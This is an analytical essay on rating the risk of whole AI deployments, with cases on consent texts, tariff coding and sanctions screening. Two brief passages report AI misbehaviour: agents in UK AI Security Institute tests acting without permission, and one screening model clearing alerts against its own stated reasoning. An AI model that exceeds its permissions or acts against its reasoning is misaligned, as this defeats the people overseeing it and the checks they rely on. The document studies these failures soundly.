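Even if a developer has tested its model for omitted side effects, the chance that an omission reaches a patient also depends on what each company has built around the model. One company might give the draft to a trial doctor who has read the clinical report, while another might send it straight to patients. A rating of the whole system accounts for these differences.

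### The argument from safety engineering

Accidents can happen even when no part of a system fails. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs normally produced stray signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as evidence of a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required, and the spacecraft crashed.

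Something similar could happen when the medical-device importer's assistant drafts a consent text from its own summary of a clinical report. If the summary has to fit on one page, the assistant might leave out a rare but serious side effect. A reviewer could then confirm that the consent text covers every side effect in the summary, and the patient still wouldn't learn of the danger. Testing the steps one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each was carried out as instructed.

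Leveson distinguishes reliability, the probability that something meets its requirements, from safety, the absence of accidents. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. She also cites guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. On this view, a component's risk depends on where it is used, so no risk label for a model or a task can be right everywhere.

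*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the argument to AI and concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A company that can't afford the best model may therefore still be able to deploy a safe system. For example, an assistant that often suggests the wrong tariff code may do little damage if a broker looks up every code independently.

The argument goes too far if it means that no component is dangerous in itself. Leveson writes that software cannot be unsafe because only physical things can inflict damage, but this fits rockets better than AI. Wrongly refusing someone's benefit claim harms them without physical damage, and a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any surroundings. Even then, the surroundings matter somewhat. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that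 advanced models operate behind input filters, output monitoring and identity checks, which may interact in ways that studying each one alone would not reveal.

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is Leveson's method for finding such interactions. Analysts start from a loss they want to prevent, such as a patient joining a trial without knowing of a serious side effect. They then map who or what controls each step and ask when a control action would be unsafe. Here, the reviewer's approval is unsafe if the text omits the side effect. Finally, they look for reasons the reviewer might approve it anyway, such as believing that the summary is complete. Leveson considers mistaken beliefs about the situation the most common cause of accidents from unsafe control actions. In this case, the company can easily correct the belief by giving the reviewer the full report.

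The analysis lists dangerous scenarios but doesn't rate a deployment's risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that Leveson also regards the probability of an accident as unknowable. The method therefore offers no obvious way to rank deployments, and a regulator with thousands of them to sort needs a cruder one.

### Rating a function in its setting

Medical regulators have a cruder scheme. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), sets out a grid for software that has a medical purpose but isn't part of a hardware device. The category depends on how important the software's information is to the medical decision and on the patient's condition. Category IV software has the highest impact on patients or public health, according to the FDA.

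| Patient's situation | Information used to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information belongs in the "treat or diagnose" column if someone will use it to act immediately or soon. It drives management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by flagging early signs of a disease. If no one will act on it in the near term, it only informs management.

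A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. A situation is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or if prompt treatment is important to limit irreversible harm.

A program that analyses heart rhythms falls in category IV if paramedics use it to decide whether to shock a patient who has collapsed, but in category I if a clinic uses it to add background information to the file of someone with a minor, stable condition. IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without a specialist's support, which raises the category by one.

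The grid leaves out much of what Leveson would include. IMDRF lists other influences on patient safety, such as how heavily users rely on the output and whether they can detect an error, but these do not directly change the category. IMDRF chose two factors that a manufacturer can state when describing the intended use. This seems a sensible compromise, since a manufacturer can't know before sale how carefully each hospital's staff will read the output. Error detection still affects the category indirectly, because one mark of a "serious" rather than "critical" situation is that the user has time to notice a wrong recommendation.

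Canada's questionnaire for federal projects, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, goes much further. Irigoyen and colleagues report that it covers many aspects of the system, including its data, logic, privacy, bias and human fallbacks. A Level I project needs only basic documentation. Level IV, which they illustrate with immigration and parole decisions, requires external peer review, source-code transparency, plain-language explanations, a live human override and yearly recertification. The results are public, and the Treasury Board can suspend a project that ignores the assessment.

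Canada can ask for this much detail because the department that answers the questions also decides how to use the system. A vendor that sells to 500 clinics could not answer on their behalf. But the department has a motive to play down the risk of its own project, and publication can only partly correct for this.

### Linked systems under EU law

The EU's list of uses also allows some rating of whole systems. Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system whose combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the combination serves a listed use, it is high-risk. When such a combination influences key aspects of the decision, its individual modules can't rely on the four exemptions in Article 6(3).

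Suppose a benefits office uses one AI module to turn scanned claims into structured data, another to find the relevant law, and a third to recommend a decision based on both. The data converter and the search tool might each be exempt on their own, but when linked to the recommender they become part of a single high-risk system. This is reasonable because if the converter drops the page with a doctor's letter, the recommender may work correctly and still reject a valid claim.

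Paragraph 75 extends this treatment to agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Paragraph 90 confirms that a system performing, for example, a narrow procedural task loses its exemption inside such a combination. Read literally, though, it denies the exemption to any part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems", whether or not that part affects a decision. It also cites paragraph 72, which is about evaluating natural persons. The Commission presumably meant paragraph 75, in which case an agent's component would lose its exemption only if the linked actions served a high-risk purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm commentary, likewise ties the loss of the exemption to material influence on an individual decision, which seems the better reading.

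Paragraph 76 makes an exception for functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system. The Commission does not define this phrase, but it attaches conditions:

- A procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case.
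- A function falls outside the high-risk class altogether if it is genuinely separable, goes into service independently and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose.

Software that books claimants' appointments would probably qualify, because the office would reach the same decisions without it. The data converter would not, even if the office bought it from another vendor and ran it on another server.

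Engineers have a similar idea, called decoupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to decoupling. Designers divide the airspace into sectors, limit and control the handoffs between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. For AI systems, this suggests asking whether an error in one module can affect the decision, rather than who sold the module.

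Paragraph 75 leaves two gaps. It helps only when the combined purpose is on the list. None of the importer's four jobs is on it, so linking them does not make the assistant high-risk, even if the consent text depends heavily on the summary. The paragraph also leaves open who must classify the combination when a customer connects modules from several vendors. Under Article 25, that responsibility may fall on the customer, which here is the benefits office.

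### Ten steps at 99%

Linking steps also changes how often the work goes wrong. Suppose the importer's assistant handles each shipment in ten steps, from reading the invoice to preparing the customs form. If each step is 99% reliable and fails independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90.4\%.$$

About 96 of every 1,000 shipments would contain at least one error, though the vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for every step.

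Independence is a doubtful assumption when the same model performs all the steps. Suppose half of each step's errors come from a shared cause that spoils all ten steps at once, such as misunderstanding what the product is. The shared cause strikes 0.5% of shipments, and the chance that all ten steps succeed becomes

$$0.995 \times \left(\frac{0.99}{0.995}\right)^{10} \approx 94.6\%.$$

The success rate rises because the errors cluster in fewer shipments. If every error were shared, it would be 99%.

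A check can help more if it does not share the model's blind spots. Suppose a person reviews the finished work and corrects 80% of the faulty shipments. Suppose a second copy of the model, used instead, corrects 80% of ordinary errors but none that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the first. If such misunderstandings cause half of the faulty shipments, the second copy corrects only 40% of the total.

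| Assumptions | Shipments with no remaining error | Faulty shipments per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no check | 90.4% | 96 |
| Half of each step's errors shared, no check | 94.6% | 54 |
| All errors shared, no check | 99.0% | 10 |
| Independent errors, person corrects 80% of faulty shipments | 98.1% | 19 |
| Independent errors, second copy of the model corrects 40% | 94.3% | 57 |

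Leveson would distrust all these figures. In her Communications of the ACM column, she criticises combining components' reliabilities as if they failed independently. She writes that in virtually every accident she has examined, a risk assessment of the system had shown that the accident would not happen. The calculation also misses cases like the one-page summary, in which every step succeeds and the patient is still misinformed. Still, it shows that one can infer very little about the finished work from a vendor's accuracy figure for one step.

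Removing a hazard can be better than adding more checks. Dulac and colleagues recommend removing hazards where possible, and they rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safer. Added safeguards can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A company can often remove a hazard from an AI system by taking away a permission.

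### Permissions, reversibility and autonomy

Suppose the importer also asks its assistant to handle payments to suppliers. If the assistant can only draft a payment, it cannot send money to the wrong account by itself. If it has access to the bank account, one mistake might cost €5,000. If the bank holds payments for a day and someone checks them each evening, the company can probably stop the payment. But if the bank sends payments immediately and the assistant can repeat the mistake 200 times before anyone looks, the company could lose €1 million.

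The model and task description stay the same throughout, but three things change: the assistant's permissions, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and its autonomy (how much it does before a person intervenes).

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the 2014 grid, takes a similar view of medical software. It names varying degrees of autonomy as a source of distinctive risks, and recommends describing how, where, when and by whom the software will be used and modified. It treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. This principle extends easily to AI agents, so a payment assistant with access to the bank account should get a different label from one without. The supplement itself is not a general framework for AI agents and assigns no levels of autonomy.

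A missing permission should usually lower a risk label more than a human reviewer does, because it reduces the damage a wrong output can do, whereas a reviewer mostly makes the damage less likely and may get tired. But the system must actually lack the access. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which agents acted without permission, suggest that telling a system not to use a bank account is a much weaker limit than giving it no login.

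The EU gives little weight to any of this when it lists high-risk uses. A recruitment tool that drafts a ranking of candidates and one that sends rejection letters are both high-risk, because both serve a listed purpose. The European Commission considers the type and degree of human involvement only as evidence for an exemption, for example to show that a task is merely preparatory.

### Cost, comparison and change

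Assessing a whole system is expensive. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system in certain high-risk cases. Classification is only part of compliance, but the figures give a sense of scale. A vendor with 200 customers would pay almost €4.8 million if it had to spend even the lower amount on each customer's configuration.

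Much of that work would be repetition. The vendor could assess the common parts once, leaving each customer to answer a few questions about permissions, users and what happens to the output. The medical grid shows that a scheme can account for the setting using only two facts. For a tool that summarises internal meetings, even a short assessment may not be worth the effort, so a simple first screen would still be useful.

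Classifying the whole system makes assessments harder to compare across firms. Two importers with the same software should get different labels if only one lets it send payments, but they might also get different labels because their assessors disagreed about what the system includes. One assessor might include the overworked employee who reviews the output, while the other includes only the software.

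Such choices can have serious consequences. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the 1979 crash of a DC-10 in Chicago, which American investigators blamed on a crack caused by maintenance. They did not also blame a design flaw in the wing, so the manufacturer did not have to correct it, and the flaw led to later accidents.

A more thorough analysis may not solve this. *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether the accident model behind STPA, which engineers have used in other complex fields, will be as useful for AI. It also warns that people are more likely to assume a system is safe when the analysis it passed was more detailed. Regulators could at least make assessments more comparable by setting a minimum boundary for the system, perhaps from the source of the input to the person who bears the consequences.

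System labels also go out of date quickly. A vendor may update its model every month, and an office manager can connect a new tool in minutes. IMDRF recommends revisiting the risk whenever the software, its scope or its documentation changes, so an AI agent could need almost constant reassessment. A label based on the model or the occupation would last longer, but partly because it doesn't reflect changes that matter, such as the importer letting its assistant send consent texts directly to patients.

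The importer could reduce the work by rating the assistant at the widest permissions its administrators allow, and reassessing it only when someone wants to exceed them. If the rating assumes that the assistant can draft consent texts but not send them, a new document template would not require a new label, but giving the assistant its own mailbox would. A model update can change how often the assistant omits a side effect but not how badly the omission could hurt a patient, so the company should repeat its tests after an update even if the label stays the same.

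## Tariff codes: can the stakes be read off the task?

The medical-device importer's assistant assigns tariff codes by reading a description of a product and returning a number. A wrong number can cost the company nothing or several million dollars. The task has the same description in both cases, and it sounds like the most clerical of the assistant's four jobs.

### How a product gets its code

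Customs authorities almost everywhere use the Harmonized System, a catalogue of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, the next two the heading and the next two the subheading. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) explains that these six digits are the same in all participating countries and that the United States adds four more.

The first eight digits normally determine the US duty rate, and the last two are for trade statistics. Harmonize's *How We Achieved 96.5% HTS Classification Accuracy with AI*, an article by a seller of tariff-coding software, gives the example of knitted cotton T-shirts, coded 6109.10.0012 for men and 6109.10.0040 for women. Confusing the two codes makes the statistics less accurate but doesn't change the ordinary duty.

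Classifiers choose a code by applying six General Rules of Interpretation in order, starting with the wording of the headings and the legal notes attached to them. Later rules cover cases this leaves open. For example, a composite product can be classified by the material that gives it its essential character.

Suppose the importer buys a plastic clamp that pinches shut the tubing of one of its devices. Under a note to the chapter on instruments, a part is generally classified with the medical instrument if it is suitable for use solely or principally with that instrument. Otherwise, the clamp may be classified as a plastic article. At ordinary US rates, the medical code is duty-free, while the catch-all code for plastic articles carries a 5.3% duty. The invoice might list only "plastic clamp, white", which isn't enough to choose between the two codes. Business Law Today's *Customs Business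 Confusion* notes that the manufacturer is generally the one who knows the details needed to classify a product correctly.

Specialists disagree about codes too. US Customs and Border Protection's (CBP) *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 3901-22-127609* concerns a dispute with an importer over whether LED display panels belong with monitors for data-processing machines or with "other monitors". CBP also modified two of its own rulings to give decorative storage baskets a different code from March 2026, according to *CBP Finalizes Classification Changes for Numerous Products*, a summary by the law firm ST&R.

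### What a wrong code costs

Section 1592 of Title 19 of the US Code sets civil penalties for material false statements in import paperwork, and a wrong tariff code can count as one. The maximum penalty depends on how culpable the company was. It is twice the lost duty for negligence and four times the lost duty for gross negligence, both capped at the domestic value of the goods. For fraud, it is the full domestic value.

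Here is what those rules would mean if the importer declared the clamp duty-free and CBP decided that the 5.3% rate applied:

| | One shipment worth $2,000 | $3 million a year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid duty | $106 | $795,000 |
| Maximum penalty for negligence | $212 | $1.59 million |
| Maximum penalty for gross negligence | $424 | $3.18 million |
| Maximum penalty for fraud | Roughly $2,000 or more | Roughly $15 million or more |

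The company would owe the unpaid duty plus any penalty. If it reported a non-fraudulent error before learning of an investigation, it would normally owe only the duty and interest.

Under the statute, clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they form part of a pattern of negligent conduct, and an electronic system's unintentional repetition of an initial clerical error does not by itself create such a pattern. This would help a company whose database copied one typing mistake into 1,000 forms, but probably not one whose AI assistant misjudged what a clamp is, because that is a classification error rather than a clerical one.

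Mistakes in the other direction cost the importer instead of the government. If the clamp is duty-free but the assistant codes it as a plastic article, the company overpays by $159,000 a year. CBP staff have little reason to point out the mistake, and the company can protest only within 180 days of liquidation, when CBP makes its final calculation of the duty.

Ford's Transit Connect vans show how large the sums can get. Ford imported the vans from Turkey with rear seats and declared them as passenger vehicles, which carried a duty of 2.5%. It then removed the seats and sold the vans as cargo vehicles, which carried 25%. On a $20,000 van, the difference in duty is $4,500, and the dispute covered hundreds of thousands of vans. A trade court ruled for Ford in 2017, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2019. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims,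 with no finding of liability.

Ford's choice was deliberate, so the case provides little evidence about how often software makes mistakes. But it shows that judges can disagree about which of two adjacent headings applies, and that enough money can be at stake to justify years of litigation.

The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers. In July 2026 the Whistleblower Law Collaborative (2026), which represented a whistleblower, announced the settlement of a case alleging customs fraud by the importer Redi-Bag USA and its chief executive over Chinese-made retail carrier bags. The Act covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge, so a company that kept filing AI-generated codes after repeated warnings about them could be taking a serious risk.

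*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) points out that, besides duty, a product's code is the basis for value-added tax, anti-dumping levies and export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A wrong code could let a sensitive component leave a country without a licence, and the harm would bear no relation to the duty.

### How often AI gets the code right

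In September 2025, Yuvraj and Devarakonda tested language models on 200 rulings from CBP's public database. Each ruling is a binding decision on the code for a particular product. An AI model turned the rulings into short product descriptions, and the models under test had to supply the codes.

| Model | First six digits correct | All ten digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
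| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| ATLAS | 57.5% | 40.0% |

Yuvraj and Devarakonda made ATLAS by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly small model, on about 18,000 other rulings. This training seems to have helped mainly with the last four digits, which are specific to the United States. ATLAS and GPT-5-Thinking got the first six digits right almost equally often, but when they did, ATLAS also got the last four right 70% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-5-Thinking.

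These results are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better. Companies tend to request rulings on difficult products, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. But the model that wrote the descriptions was given the correct code and CBP's reasoning, so it may have included exactly the details that mattered, which would make the test easier than working from an invoice that says "plastic clamp, white".

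In January 2026 Harmonize reported getting 193 of 200 codes (96.5%) on the same benchmark correct to all ten digits. Its software searches 73,962 CBP rulings for similar products and passes the matches to a language model. Harmonize's collection is nearly four times as large as Yuvraj and Devarakonda's, and it comes from the same database as the test questions. Neither the article nor a second account, Harmonize's *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*, mentions removing the test rulings from the search index. If they were still there, the software could often have looked up the answer.

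The two accounts also conflict. One names GPT-4o as the underlying model and rules out corrections after classification, while the other names o3-mini and describes 17 "correction patterns" that the software applies at that stage. The first also describes the test products as coming from commercial catalogues, but Yuvraj and Devarakonda obtained them another way.

The score may still mean something, because a good broker would also find CBP's ruling on a product if one existed. But the importer also needs codes for products that nobody has asked CBP about, and the 96.5% figure is weak evidence of accuracy on those. A better test would use only rulings issued after the vendor built its index.

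None of these accuracy figures measures stakes. A wrong final digit on a T-shirt's code counts as one error, the same as confusing a passenger car with a cargo van. Harmonize does report that 97.5% of its codes were correct to eight digits, the level that normally determines duty. An importer would learn more from how much duty the software got wrong on last year's shipments than from either percentage.

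### The customs broker's licence

Assigning a tariff code is part of "customs business", and a company needs a broker's licence to do it for others. The licensing statute, as published by govinfo, allows the government to test applicants' knowledge of customs law. It also requires brokers to exercise "responsible supervision and control" over their work. A corporation can hold a licence if at least one of its officers has one, so the employee who chooses the code may not be licensed.

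The requirement does not apply to a company handling its own imports. A CBP ruling quotes the statute's exception for business conducted "solely on behalf of that person". A scheme based on occupations would therefore rate a broker's tariff-coding assistant as high risk but might rate the same assistant as low risk at the medical-device importer, even though the goods, the duty and the possible error are the same. If anything, the importer's deployment is more dangerous, because its staff are less likely to notice a wrong code.

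On 16 January 2026, CBP ruled on an unlicensed foreign platform that connected importers with brokers and used AI to suggest tariff codes. According to ST&R's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms*, CBP allowed the tool to suggest six-digit codes as general information. It held that suggesting eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who had engaged a broker through the platform was customs business, because this directed how they prepared their entry documents. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, adds that more detailed suggestions may be allowed if the tool gives only general guidance, operates independently of broker services and carries a meaningful disclaimer.

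The six-digit limit sensibly separates advice from filing, since nobody can file a US entry with only six digits, but it is a poor guide to how expensive a mistake would be. The two possible codes for Ford's vans differed at the fourth digit, and those for the clamp differ at the first. An unlicensed tool is therefore allowed to help choose the first six digits, where the most expensive mistakes occur, but not the last four, two of which usually have no effect on the duty.

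Brokers may use AI, but they have to check its output. *AI in Customs Brokerage*, an article by the software vendor TariffLens, quotes a CBP statement that a broker who relies solely on AI output for classification "likely is not exercising responsible supervision and control". CBP treats checking as part of the broker's job, however accurate the software is.

Some brokers don't see choosing the code as their main service. In Foley & Lardner's *Foley Attorneys Underscore Customs Compliance Challenges for Importers*, the trade lawyer Gregory Husisian says the broker is basically there to speed up the submission of entry information. An importer that sends its assistant's codes to a broker should therefore ask whether the broker will check them or just file them.

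Under the rules on supervision, CBP may look at more than the occupation. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation lists factors CBP may consider, including the volume and type of a broker's business, the training of its employees and how often CBP rejects its transactions. These factors describe the whole operation, and they would be just as useful for rating an AI system.

### Customs work under the EU AI Act

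The importer's tariff coding matches none of the Act's listed uses. Even the law enforcement entries would not apply, because a private company complying with its own legal obligations is not acting on behalf of a public authority, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines.

Under Recital 59 of the EU AI Act, AI systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI. The Commission applies this exclusion to work on duties, tariffs and compliance checks that are not punitive. But a customs authority that investigates crimes can count as a law-enforcement authority for that work, and its AI is then high-risk if the purpose matches a listed use.

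The Commission applies its distinction between rating goods and profiling people quite broadly. Its examples of systems that would generally not be high-risk include customs tools that sometimes process an importer's past irregularities or criminal record for drug trafficking.

This fits the Act's focus on decisions about individuals, but a system that rates only goods can still harm a person. A sole trader who imports cut flowers could lose a whole consignment if the system wrongly flags it and inspectors take four days to clear it.

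### What the label would need to include

A company cannot tell from a task label how much is at stake in tariff coding. "Classify goods according to tariff coding system" describes both the $2,000 shipment and the $15 million of clamps. Two assessors could therefore use Gao and Huang's consequence scale properly and still choose different ratings. One who imagines the shipment might choose a 2, for an easily corrected internal mistake. One who imagines the clamps might choose a 4, for legal action, or a 5 if the penalty could bankrupt the company.

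A more detailed description helps only until the duties change. Harmonize's *IEEPA Struck Down, Section 122 Takes Effect* reports that on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers, and that a new 10% tariff took effect four days later. If one of two plausible codes was exempt from the new tariff and the other was not, the difference between their duty rates grew by ten percentage points, even if the importer's products and software stayed the same.

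The tariff code on a past import can still matter after the tariff has ended. In October 2026, Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase* reported that CBP had cleared nearly 16 million more imports through its refund system in just over two weeks. But Law360's *Gov't Probing Violations Of Trump's Illegal Tariffs, Experts Say* describes continuing investigations into possible violations of the tariffs the court struck down.

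The duty can also depend on the country of origin, so even a correct code is not enough to determine what the importer owes. ST&R summarises one ruling that changed the origin of certain air purifiers from China to Vietnam.

Rating the model would miss all of this, and here it could also rank the options in the wrong order. Llama 3.3 70B took roughly $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but after a little extra training on rulings it gave more correct codes than GPT-5-Thinking.

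A rating of the system can account for the missing facts. The most important are the difference in duty between the plausible codes, the value of the goods and whether the company reuses the code, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the importer's 5,000 codes a year cover only 300 distinct products, and the assistant saves each product's code for later shipments. One wrong code for the clamp would then affect every shipment of clamps until someone noticed. If the assistant chose the code afresh for each shipment, its mistakes might be inconsistent enough to attract attention.

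But saving codes also reduces the time needed for checking. If each check takes 20 minutes, the average Harmonize assumes for manual classification, a person would need about 1,667 hours to check all 5,000 codes but only 100 hours to check each product once. The company would have to repeat the check when a product or its tariff changed.

Harmonize and TariffLens both suggest using the software's confidence to decide which codes people should review. That is a reasonable way to find likely errors, but confidence doesn't measure how large those errors would be. Suppose the software is 97% confident that the clamp is duty-free, and that its confidence is accurate. With $159,000 a year at stake, the expected unpaid duty is $4,770. For a single $2,000 shipment with the same difference in duty rate and only 60% confidence, it is about $42. The importer should check the clamp first, even though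 the software's confidence is much higher for the clamp.

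## Sanctions screening: does a later human check lower the stakes?

A person who reviews tariff codes can check any of them, but sanctions reviewers normally see only the names that software has flagged. They can therefore correct a false alarm, but they normally won't see a match that the software missed.

### How screening works

Screening usually takes three steps. Software compares the names of customers or suppliers with the sanctions lists and raises an alert when two names are similar enough. A first-level analyst then compares other details, such as dates of birth, and clears the alerts that clearly concern someone else. A second-level investigator examines the rest.

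Most alerts are false, because many innocent people have names like those on the lists. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the online bank Starling got about 48,000 alerts when it rescreened 3.5 million customers in February 2023. At ten minutes each, the first-level review alone would take 8,000 hours. The work is repetitive and follows written rules, so banks have good reason to consider giving it to AI.

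The medical-device importer has far fewer names to check. Suppose its assistant does the first two steps together, searching the lists and reporting to the compliance manager only the suppliers it classifies as listed.

### What a missed match costs

Civil liability for breaching US sanctions is generally strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it did not know it was dealing with someone on the list. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), from the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, describes why Apple paid such a penalty.

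In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, as a significant narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its developers the same day, but its tool failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. "D.o.o." is the Slovenian suffix for a limited company, and the address in Apple's records matched the one on the list. OFAC had also listed the company's owner. Apple had the owner's full name on file as an account administrator, but it screened only developers.

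Apple took two years to identify the company and made 47 payments associated with its apps. The maximum penalty was $74.3 million, but Apple had reported itself and OFAC did not consider the case egregious, so they settled for $466,912. Even where liability is strict, then, a company's conduct greatly affects the size of the penalty.

Starling made a cruder mistake: from July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting meant that it screened individual customers against only the 39 of 3,088 listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. For the last seven months of that period, the system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers, and the bank kept no alert statistics that might have made someone suspicious. At least one listed person opened an account. Starling had rated its own sanctions risk as low. The FCA fined it £28,959,426 for the screening failure and for opening more than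 54,000 accounts for higher-risk customers despite a ban on doing so.

Better analysts would hardly have helped either company, because the software never gave them the alerts they needed.

### What a false match costs

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in California. Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021), a law-firm article, recounts that a report from the credit bureau TransUnion linked his name to OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A salesperson then refused him the sale, explaining that he appeared on a list of terrorists.

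According to JD Supra, the alert read "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE." That was literally true, but the salesperson took it to mean that Ramirez was the person on the list. So a person did see the alert before it affected the customer, but that person had neither the training nor the information to spot the mistake.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. For 1,853 of them, TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alerts. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*). The ruling excluded the 6,332 people whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. It also overturned most of a $40 million judgment (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021).

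The distinction makes sense for damages but less for a risk label, which has to cover harm that has not happened yet. Any of the 8,185 people would have faced the same treatment if a business had run a credit check on them.

If a trained analyst had compared dates of birth before TransUnion released the report, the worst outcome for Ramirez would probably have been a short wait. A check that comes before anyone acts on a false match can therefore reduce the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood.

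### Can AI do the first-level review?

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested three models, choosing ones with downloadable weights because Turkish rules make it hard for banks to send customer data abroad. Huyut took 7,103 entries for individuals from the UK and EU sanctions lists (5,296 people, since the lists overlap) and invented 12,200 bank customers.

Of these customers, 1,200 were listed people under their own names, aliases or variations such as typing errors and Turkish spellings. Half had the right date of birth, and the rest had a small discrepancy, such as the day and month swapped. The other 11,000 customers were not on the list, though many had a listed person's name, or the same date of birth and a similar surname.

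A program that measures the similarity of names raised 5,823 alerts. The models and three simple rules then cleared or escalated each alert. The models followed a written policy that let them clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. Small date discrepancies and different spellings of one name did not count as such evidence.

| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | The same, without the faulty records | Innocent people escalated per 1,000 customers |
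|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 0% | 0% | 135.5 |
| Escalate only exact date matches | 49.1% | Not reported | 24.4 |
| Clear only conflicting dates | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The percentages leave out listed people whose own entry raised no alert.

The models saved work because they could assess names. If an innocent customer shares a listed person's date of birth and has a similar surname, a rule that clears alerts only when the dates conflict has to escalate the alert, but a model can clear it because the surnames are different. Gemma escalated 7 innocent customers, compared with 298 under the date rule.

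**The faulty records.** Huyut decided in advance that a model would pass the safety test if the data ruled out the model wrongly clearing listed people at a rate two or more percentage points above the date rule's. All three models passed. But the rule should not have wrongly cleared anyone, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced the rule's errors to 21 customers. When making small changes to dates, Huyut's program had sometimes changed a day between the 28th and the 31st to the 18th, which the policy counted as a conflict. Without those customers, the rule wrongly cleared nobody and all three models failed.

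This reversal counts less against the models than it seems to, because they caught listed people whom the rule let through, even though this broke the policy. Huyut's counts imply that 20 of the 21 customers triggered an alert on their own list entry, and that DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20 while Qwen escalated 19. In a real bank, a sanctioned person might give a false date of birth, or the list might contain a wrong one. The rule's perfect score depends on neither happening in the dataset.

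Still, the models each wrongly cleared between 17 and 24 people whom the rule caught. DeepSeek's errors came mostly from treating small date discrepancies as conflicts, which the policy expressly forbade. Gemma's came mostly from mistaking variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 errors, Qwen cleared the alert even though its assessment pointed towards escalation, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning could have found nothing wrong.

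Whether fewer investigations justify the extra misses depends partly on values. In this experiment, Gemma spared about 17 innocent people an investigation for each listed person it wrongly cleared. At a real bank, far fewer than one in ten customers would be listed, so the ratio would probably be much higher. But an unnecessary investigation may only delay the customer, while a missed match breaches the law.

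These were also fairly small models, which Huyut ran without extended reasoning. Larger ones might do better.

### The names that raised no alert

Most of the listed people who got through were missed at name matching, so there was no alert for a model or rule to review. Name matching found everyone listed under an exact name or alias, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. It found 90.5% of those with Turkish versions of Cyrillic names.

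Altogether, 83 of the 1,200 listed customers raised no alert on their own entry, including 62 with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. Even a perfect first-level analyst would have caught none of the 83. Huyut also tried an AI search that converts names into lists of numbers and compares those, and that can use a name's original script. The search raised the 69% only to 74%.

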